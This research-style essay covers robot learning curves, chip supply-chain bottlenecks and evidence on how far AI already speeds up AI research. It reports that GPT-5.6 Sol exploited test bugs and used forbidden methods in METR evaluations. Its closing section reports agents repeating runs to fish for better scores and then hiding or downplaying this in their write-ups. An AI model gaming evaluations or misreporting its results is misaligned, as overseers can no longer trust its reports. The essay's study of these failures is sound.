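No one has trustworthy data on how quickly robot costs fall as production grows, so Davidson and Hadshar look at how many times production had to double in other fields before costs halved. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, between two and ten for agriculture, and only 0.2 for computer chips, a well-known exception. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one for robots but does not provide its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the stock of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

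Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years and multiply the stock by 8. The next three take a year and a half and multiply it by 8 again, so the stock has grown 64-fold after 4.5 years. Without learning, the same growth would take six years, and the difference grows quickly with further doublings.

| Doublings of the stock before the doubling time halves | Years to grow 64-fold | Years to grow about 1,000-fold |
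|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| No learning | 6.0 | 10.0 |

If the doubling time halves after every three doublings of the stock, the growth rate rises with the cube root of the stock, which corresponds to a feedback strength of about 1.33. Infinitely many doublings would take six years in total, so some limit must slow the growth before then.

Energy is one limit on the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, if each used as little energy as a human body. Companies had made about 100,000 by 2025, so reaching that number would take a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it would end at about eight and a half hours. If it halves after every five, it would end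 at about six days. If it halves after every one, it would end at a small fraction of a second. That last result is absurd, so learning curves measured over a modest range evidently cannot be trusted over a billionfold increase.

For this reason, Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limit on living things. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Some bacteria double within an hour, but Davidson and Hadshar exclude them because they may be too simple to build complex machines. Flies and rats have brains and can act on what they sense, which is closer to what the robots would have to do. Davidson and Hadshar therefore take days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for robots.

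They expect such speeds in the third stage, when very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small objects are quicker to make, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can absorb material faster. But a fruit fly lives on food that other organisms have already made, whereas an industrial system would also have to build its own energy supply. Shulman makes this point about bacteria, which reach their fastest rates only in ideal conditions that they don't create themselves. These organisms show that physics allows complex things to copy themselves within days. It is much less certain that a whole industrial economy could do the same, but the case for rapid growth from ordinary robots does not depend on it.

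### What more fabs would change for AI

Robots matter to AI progress mainly because they could build and run more fabs, as well as the power plants and data centers that chips need. Forethought estimates that chip production could give AI about 100,000 times as much computing power using energy captured on Earth. In recent years, each thousandfold increase in training compute and efficiency combined has brought an advance about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that measure, chip production alone could provide somewhat less than two such advances. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would allow another billionfold increase, enough for three more advances of that size.

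More chips would also weaken the main objection to the software loop. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, increasing labor a hundredfold only doubles research effort, but increasing chips by the same factor as well raises it a hundredfold. A software loop that had faded for lack of experiments might then start again.

Progress could start slowly and then become very rapid. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software and chip technology cannot sustain acceleration by themselves. AI progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace while robots build up industry, and then speeds up until computing power and efficiency together double within months or less. In another, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then improves more slowly, and progress accelerates again only after a period of industrial growth. AI far beyond human ability would then arrive after a visible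 physical buildout, instead of being developed inside existing data centers.

This would also spread power more widely than a software explosion. The owners of the best chips and algorithms could control a software explosion, and most of those owners are in the United States. An explosion that depended on mining, construction and energy would involve many more countries. Forethought thinks it would favor those with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states.

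All of this requires chip production to keep up with the rest of industry. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centers are only 0.5 percent of output, so he doubts that chips would hold it back much. But a small industry can still delay the others if it cannot expand quickly, and fabs take years to build and rely on a few specialized suppliers. When a reader raised this problem in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replied that he was skeptical of a chip bottleneck but had not investigated it in detail.

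## The view that the chip supply chain sets the pace

Chipmakers plan their factories around shortages and expect the current one to last. ASML's chief executive said in 2026 that its customers expect to fall short of demand until at least 2028, according to a transcript from Earnings Whispers. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. It also reports that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded.

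On this view, computing power can grow only as fast as a few companies build machines, factories and power connections, whatever AI systems invent. The argument matters most if AI research needs ever more chips for experiments. If it doesn't, a slow supply chain would limit how many people can use advanced AI but would not stop AI from getting better.

### From a design to a working data center

An AI chip starts as a design at a company such as Nvidia or Google. Engineers describe what the circuits should do, check the description for errors, and decide where billions of components should go. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) reports that developing a chip takes over two years and can cost $100 million or more. The finished design usually goes to TSMC, which made about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2024.

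TSMC prints chip designs onto silicon wafers with light, one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes and which can cost $300 million each, according to RTÉ. In April 2026, ASML expected to ship 60 of its standard EUV machines that year and to have capacity for 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) had raised its 2026 forecast to around 65 and was planning 30 percent more for 2027, or about 85. It was also studying a further 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110. In October, the company said that even this would not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

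Adding a fab takes longer than adding the machines inside it. When analysts asked about new competitors, Wei said there were "no shortcuts", in remarks quoted by SemiWiki. He said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A company that started building at the end of 2026 would therefore reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

TSMC is spending heavily to have fabs ready sooner. It invested about $41 billion in 2025 and raised its 2026 plan from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Wei said on the company's October call that nearly 20 factories were under construction (Chinese transcript in 张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). For its 3-nanometer chips (a generation name, no longer a measurement), TSMC expects one new fab in Taiwan to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. Another in Taiwan and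 one in Japan should follow in 2028.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips connected by vertical wires. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and they need new fabs too. Micron told investors in December 2025 that its first new fab in Idaho would start producing wafers in mid-2027.

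Memory makers compete with TSMC for ASML's machines, so expanding memory capacity takes some of the machines that could have made processors. ASML said on its July call that customers were expanding both high-bandwidth and ordinary memory, and that newer generations of memory need more EUV layers (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

Packaging then joins the processors and memory on a shared base so data can move quickly between them. TSMC mass-produces packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once and is developing packages nine and fourteen times that area. Its 13 planned factories in Taiwan include packaging plants as well as fabs.

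Finally, the chips go into a data center. A single rack of 72 Nvidia processors gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, too much for air cooling, and uses as much electricity as 120 average American homes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. Construction can proceed while other companies make the chips, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of the two.

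### The slowest step

An AI chip needs a processor, memory, packaging and electricity, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips can run. Suppose that in one year the world can make processors for 10 million AI chips, memory for 8 million and packaging for 7 million, and has electricity for 9 million. Only 7 million chips could run. Doubling processor output would not raise that number, and increasing packaging by half would raise it by only one million, because memory would then be the limit.

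Each supplier also has to guess what the others will do. ASML must hire people and order parts well before it delivers a machine, while customers can still change their forecasts (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). A company that expects a shortage elsewhere has little reason to expand. On TSMC's October call, an analyst listed electricity, financing, high-bandwidth memory, packaging, a film used in chip packages and lasers for network equipment as possible constraints. TSMC now sends its own teams to check whether American data centers are on schedule and have power, and it said the reports so far were good.

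Much of the skill needed to make chips is also hard to transfer. Every process in a fab takes expertise to run, and combining the processes takes more. Engineers learn much of this on the production line, by tracing defects back to small differences in temperature, chemistry or timing, and they never write all of it down. An AI system trained on published text would have little information about why one fab produces more working chips than another.

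TSMC's accounts are consistent with this. The company started volume production of 2-nanometer chips at the end of 2025, and the buildup was still lowering its profit margin a year later. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. TSMC has also discussed working with Terafab, the chip project of Tesla and SpaceX, but only if TSMC runs the factory. None of this proves that unwritten knowledge is the obstacle, since wages, building costs and expensive new equipment would also reduce margins abroad.

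A shortage of engineers makes the problem worse. The American industry association expects about 115,000 new semiconductor jobs in the United States by 2030, and 67,000 of them may go unfilled. The Stanford review calls trained people "the only real source of new ideas" in the industry. AI could reduce the industry's dependence on trained people sooner than it could shorten the time it takes to build a factory.

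### How supply has grown so fast anyway

Computing power has grown very quickly despite shortages. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes an exceptional surge in 2023. A more recent estimate, which covers only new chips, is that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year as well. Sales growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

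Better chips account for part of the 2.5-fold yearly growth. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, so spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year to account for the rest (2.5 ÷ 1.49). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older forecast, divided growth similarly, with 1.35-fold a year from better chips and 1.65-fold from more of them.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's own AI chips, which it develops with Broadcom, rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 21 percent more powerful.

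Chips will probably keep improving, but no longer mainly through cheaper transistors. The cost per transistor fell for decades, then leveled off around 2012. Recent gains have come more from circuits specialized for AI and from packaging, and they arrive unevenly. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Some of the improvement per chip comes from putting more silicon into each package, which uses more of a fab's output.

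The fastest way to make more AI chips is to take capacity from other products. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometer lines to make 3-nanometer chips, and memory makers have moved production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory. Micron estimates that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, so the switch leaves much less memory for phones and computers.

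Growth from taking over other products' production capacity will run out. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and phones brought in 21 percent. If high-performance computing took over the rest of TSMC's production at today's prices, its revenue would grow about 1.5-fold, and this could happen only once. AI chips could grow more than that, because they could also replace the ordinary processors in the category, but TSMC's total capacity would still limit them.

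New fabs and machines can keep adding capacity for much longer, but slowly. If the number of chips grew 30 percent a year, in line with ASML's plans, and chips kept improving by 49 percent a year, the computing power sold would grow about 1.9-fold a year. Over five years, it would grow 27-fold instead of nearly 100-fold. This is a crude estimate of what a supply limit might look like, because performance per dollar is not the same as performance per wafer, and chipmakers can also upgrade old machines to print faster.

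The leading AI companies could slow down more than the industry as a whole, because they have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Suppose a company starts with 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruples its stock every year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2024 and 2025. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, the company will have more than half of it after three and a half years and will need all of it within five. Epoch AI expects the growth of the top laboratories to depend on total chip production within a few years. Speeding up that production would then take dramatic economic changes, since AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

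I think this is the best argument for the supply-chain view, because the laboratories lose a source of growth by becoming large, even if chip production doesn't slow down.

However, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and newer hardware has improved at both. The number of artificial researchers could therefore grow faster than raw computing capacity, although their experiments would still need chips.

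### What AI already does for chip design

Google has used AI to lay out several generations of its own AI chips. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned by trial and error where to put large blocks of circuitry. They reported that it produced layouts in less than six hours that were as good as or better than those of human engineers.

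Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They tried to reproduce the method and found that commercial software and a much older optimization technique generally did better. Google's team replied that the test had skipped AlphaChip's training on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Google's own designs are secret. Google manufactures chips with these layouts, which shows that the layouts work but not that another method would have done worse.

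There is less dispute about smaller circuits. Nvidia reported in 2022 that AI had designed arithmetic circuits, one of them 25 percent smaller than the version from standard tools and just as fast. The generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 has nearly 13,000 instances of such circuits. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimized. Google planned to use the change in a future chip.

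AI can also help with verification, which means checking that a design does what its engineers intended. Agents can write tests, run them and trace a failure to its cause. This could save more time than faster layout does, because an error found only after the chip is manufactured can delay it by months.

Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to automate chip design and use the resulting chips to build better AI. The company raised $300 million in January 2026 at a $4 billion valuation. Investors evidently think that a fast chip-technology loop is possible, or at least that automated design will be a good business.

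Faster chip design would get more performance out of each wafer, but it would not speed up the construction of fabs. If AI cut the design of a chip from 24 months to 6, the chip would be ready 18 months earlier, but TSMC would print it on the same number of wafers. Suppose companies release a new design every two years and each doubles performance, a gain of 41 percent a year. If they could release one every year and each still doubled performance, the yearly gain would be 100 percent. It is doubtful that each would, since some of the gain in each generation comes from new manufacturing processes, which have their own delays. TSMC, for example, plans to wait until 2030 to start using ASML's next kind of EUV machine, because it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough by then.

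AI can also raise the output of existing fabs. If 70 percent of the chips on a wafer work and AI helps engineers raise that to 90 percent, the fab produces 29 percent more working chips with no new machines. This gain is limited too, because yield cannot exceed 100 percent. In October 2025, ASML said it was building AI from the French company Mistral into its products to make its machines more productive and raise its customers' yields, I-Connect007 reported.

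### Electricity, money and consent

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice the roughly 485 they used in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities would account for three quarters of the increase. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support. The agency says shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are also holding back growth.

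That projection is hard to reconcile with 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power. Three quarters of the increase is a little under 390 terawatt-hours. Even if AI facilities used only a tenth of all data-center electricity in 2025, their consumption would grow about ninefold by 2030. Five years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply computing power almost 100-fold, so chips would need to do about 11 times as much computing per unit of electricity to make up the difference. If the facilities' 2025 share was larger, chips would have to improve even more. Otherwise, either the agency's forecast is too low or computing power will grow more slowly.

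China's experience shows that plentiful electricity is not enough without advanced chips. Huawei has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, so Horinger has roughly 105,000. According to Epoch AI's November study of the site, China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, which makes advanced chips much harder to manufacture there.

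Money may also become scarcer. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-center construction. TSMC and ASML had confirmed their expansion plans in mid-October, before the worst of the fall. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for new machines, though they don't cancel existing orders. Because fabs take years to build, a cut in investment in 2027 would reduce the supply of chips around 2030.

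Voters can also reject data centers. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten US states on November 3, 2026, that would restrict them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers in almost all cases. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Developers can often build somewhere else, so a local defeat probably delays a project or makes it more expensive. But moving will not help much if most of the places with good grid connections refuse.

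### What abundant AI labor could relieve

The weakest-link argument is convincing when AI speeds up one step, but less so if AI can do the mental work at every step. In the earlier example, doubling the output of processors added no working chips, but raising all four limits by half would increase the number from 7 million to 10.5 million. A company with millions of artificial engineers could put some of them to work on whichever step was slowest, and move them when a different step became the slowest.

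Human engineers already find ways to add capacity without new buildings. ASML said in July that all its planned expansion would fit inside its existing factories, with no new clean rooms. TSMC expects its Arizona fab to open slightly ahead of schedule. The extra fab in Taiwan that Wei announced in October 2026 is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. TSMC had presumably done some of the preparation before the announcement, however, and full output will take longer. Better planning and faster problem-solving can clearly shorten some of these delays.

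| Step | What AI labor could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Circuits, layout and verification | Making and testing the first chips |
| Lithography machines | Engineering, planning and fault-finding | Making, assembling and aligning precision parts |
| Fabs | Construction plans, process settings and the search for defects | Building, installing machines and running test wafers |
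| Memory and packaging | Design, scheduling and yield | New production lines |
| Data centers | Site plans, cooling design and grid studies | Transformers, power lines and permission to build |

The work in the last column requires physical labor and materials. AI could direct human workers well, and robots might eventually take over the building work, but wafers would still take time to pass through a fab. Engineers often can't tell whether a process change has worked until the wafers are finished. If that takes three months, they can learn from at most four consecutive rounds of tests a year. AI could run more variations in each round and choose them better, or find ways to measure the results earlier. The fab's unwritten skills would also be easier to learn if companies gave AI access to their machines, sensor records and staff.

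Expanding the chip supply also takes permission, which extra engineering doesn't produce. Towns can vote against data centers, investors can decline to pay for fabs, and governments can block exports of chipmaking machines. They can also restrict exports of raw materials, as China did in December 2024 when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to American chip controls. A country that cannot buy an EUV machine could use AI engineers to help develop its own, but it would still have to build the suppliers, machines and fabs before it could make more chips.

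## How much AI contributes to AI research now

All four views assume that AI already does some of the research, so they all depend on how much it does. Most published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and most count activity, such as lines of code, hours of agent work and dollars spent on computing. None of these figures is a progress multiplier, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it from them.

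### Code and output at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day has also grown, after staying flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level.

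Together, these two figures suggest that most of Claude's code added to what engineers already produced. If Claude wrote 80 percent of the new total, the remaining fifth is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. If Claude's share was 90 percent, the remainder is still 0.8 times the old total. Other software generated some of that remainder automatically, so people may be typing much less than they used to. But the company is getting a lot of code it previously did without, and the value of that code is hard to judge.

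Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and one of its examples shows why. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic did not save that time, because no one would have spent it on these fixes.

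Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code rose, and it now has Claude read every proposed change first. When the company tested this automated review on past changes, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Many employees, though not all, think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

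The best-known estimate of uplift comes from a March 2026 poll. Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The wording helps because it excludes work that people took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

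Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that outsiders can't tell what the fourfold figure means. Redwood would rather know the "serial labor acceleration", which is how much faster every employee would have to work to match the benefit of AI help. The two can differ a good deal, because a researcher who produces four times as many scripts and charts doesn't necessarily finish a project in a quarter of the time.

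Experimental evidence also suggests that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI but afterward believed that it had cut their time by 20 percent, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold.

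The finding that AI slowed people down is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools of early 2025 could not work alone for hours. METR had more trouble running a follow-up trial because many developers did not want to do half of their tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. This probably made AI look less useful than it was.

Anthropic still relies heavily on staff opinion in its safety decisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based its February 2026 judgment on Claude Opus 4.6 primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the tests it would otherwise have used. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was looking for effects on progress itself. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that the company attributed the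 recent gains to human researchers' advances. Some employees had at first credited AI with large wins, but their claims did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August 2026. Before June, its agents had worked fewer hours than its people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure means 24.8 hours of agent runtime for every eight-hour human day, including agents that run in parallel and agents that other agents start. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for each human day, but it measures time spent rather than output, so six hours on a dead end count as much as six hours on a crucial bug.

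Spending has risen even faster than runtime. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI counts project managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers here.

The increase was very uneven. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart, in which daily spending was close to zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June, and then jumped to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the jump shows how keen researchers were to use a new and perhaps more expensive model, not that they got four times as much done as in July.

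The 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that OpenAI devotes to coding agents must have started from 1 percent or less, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) adds that internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), grew about 22-fold over the same six months. The company notes that neither figure measures research progress on its own. Still, the chips that run the agents could have been running experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently thinks the agents' work is worth a growing part of its research budget.

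OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of everything, with especially large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Fewer researchers came to office hours for help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI states that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The small share of planning would be weak evidence of this on its own, since an important decision can fit in one sentence.

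Between January and July, agents became more successful at tasks of several lengths, measured by how long a person would take. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain.

How much time an agent saves on these tasks depends on how much attention it needs. A person who spends half an hour instructing, correcting and checking an agent on a six-hour task gets 12 times as much done per hour of their own time, but only three times as much if this takes two hours. OpenAI does not report how long the interventions lasted, so the intervention rate is consistent with either case.

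Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had grown a lot, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents' help.

Google DeepMind has published a smaller but more precise result. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* describes the company's 2025 announcement that one of its AI models had made its own training more efficient. The system, AlphaEvolve, sped up an important piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. That piece must therefore have accounted for only about 5 percent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centers, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing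 power. Such savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but doubling the pace of progress would take a great many of them.

### What agents can do in tests

Tests can measure what AI does alone, while company records mix its contributions with people's. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could handle four-minute software tasks in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks a year after that. The time horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four, so it grows roughly eightfold a year instead of threefold.

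This measure has become less useful as models have improved. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR had few longer tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts, so METR (2026) did not consider the number reliable. METR judged from other evidence, some of which OpenAI supplied, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's published account.

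Anthropic runs a more specialized test each time it releases a model. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

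A similar test at OpenAI had a very different result. The agent gets one H100 chip and tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a given standard. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the best human solution cuts that time by 72.4 percent, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-5.6 Sol cut it by 9.7 percent, a speedup of about 1.1 times. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better, with a cut of 14.5 percent.

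The two tests differ in their comparisons as well as their models. Anthropic compared Claude with what one person can do in less than a day, on code with a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI compared its models with the best solution people had found. AI can be much faster than a researcher at removing ordinary inefficiencies and still be far behind what human researchers have achieved on a problem they have studied closely. Anthropic warns that its 52-fold figure does not mean real training runs would speed up by that much.

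OpenAI combines several tests of this kind into what it calls an RSI Index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent, up from 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Its scores on individual tests show where the improvement was:

| Test | What the agent does | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Finds the causes of real failures in OpenAI's experiments | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| Chip programming | Writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% |
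| Small-scale pre-training | Speeds up the training of a small language model | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| Post-training | Improves a small open model in five hours on one chip | 38.8% | 50.3% |

The debugging test is probably the most realistic. It includes 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. But someone had already noticed each bug, so the agent only had to find the cause. Because such tests leave out the work of finding problems, an index of 57.9 percent does not mean that AI can do 57.9 percent of the research.

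In the post-training test, 100 percent means matching the standard instruction-trained version of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol got halfway there, and OpenAI noted that its models often relied on a narrow set of strategies. The Decoder, however, reported that Sol had post-trained Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, on its own from a fairly vague instruction. Sol presumably had OpenAI's existing tools and training recipes to draw on, which would make the job much easier than devising a recipe in five hours. OpenAI still judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached High, the lower of its two risk thresholds for self-improvement.

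Success stories from companies cannot fill the gaps between such tests, because people are more likely to report successes than failures. METR (2026) makes this point in its July note on a new metric, the expenditure horizon, which summarizes how well an agent does on an optimization problem. METR suggests applying the metric to existing benchmarks of AI research. The metric would cover only problems where someone has already chosen what to optimize.

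### Original ideas

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark argued from public evidence that AI could already automate the engineering needed to produce today's systems. He was less sure that AI could come up with original ideas, but thought models might become creative enough to replace human researchers if current trends continued.

Anthropic had published the most favorable evidence a month earlier. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. The goal was to close the gap between the score the weaker model achieves alone and the score the stronger model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80 percent, a method that reached 70 percent would close half the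 gap. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who worked for about a week.

The agents, however, worked for a combined 800 hours, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. The agents' time was still cheap, at about $22.50 an hour, or $18,000 in total computing costs. More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents could always measure their progress. The experiment shows that AI can find new methods when it has a clear score to improve, but researchers often have to work without one.

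Anthropic has also tried to measure research taste directly. It searched real working sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. For each one, it showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

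These were moments when the researcher was likely to lose. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. At those two win rates, Mythos Preview would beat researchers overall only if they made the wrong choice at more than two thirds of such moments, which seems unlikely for skilled people. The judge might also favor suggestions that resemble its own. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence than either number alone, because every model faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. A model could also be a useful adviser before it has better taste than its users, if they can tell when its advice is good.

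Before Mythos Preview was released, METR and Epoch AI tested it on an unpublished machine-learning problem. According to *RSP Evaluations*, the model found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers called it a significant step up for real research, but found it poor at judging which ideas were good, bad at testing its hypotheses and overconfident in its conclusions. They had very little time, so a longer test might have shown more of what the model can do.

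*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most demanding test so far, an evaluation for Epoch AI called InnovationEval. An agent has to carry out a whole research project, inventing a new post-training method that improves a model as much as a method from a recent human paper that the agent has never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time and had no internet access.

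Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gains. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of them, but its method also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and removed improvements that broke the rules, 15 percent was left, and even this seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

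Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own repeated runs. This is a serious problem for automated research, because a company that has to check every result by hand loses much of the time it hoped to save.

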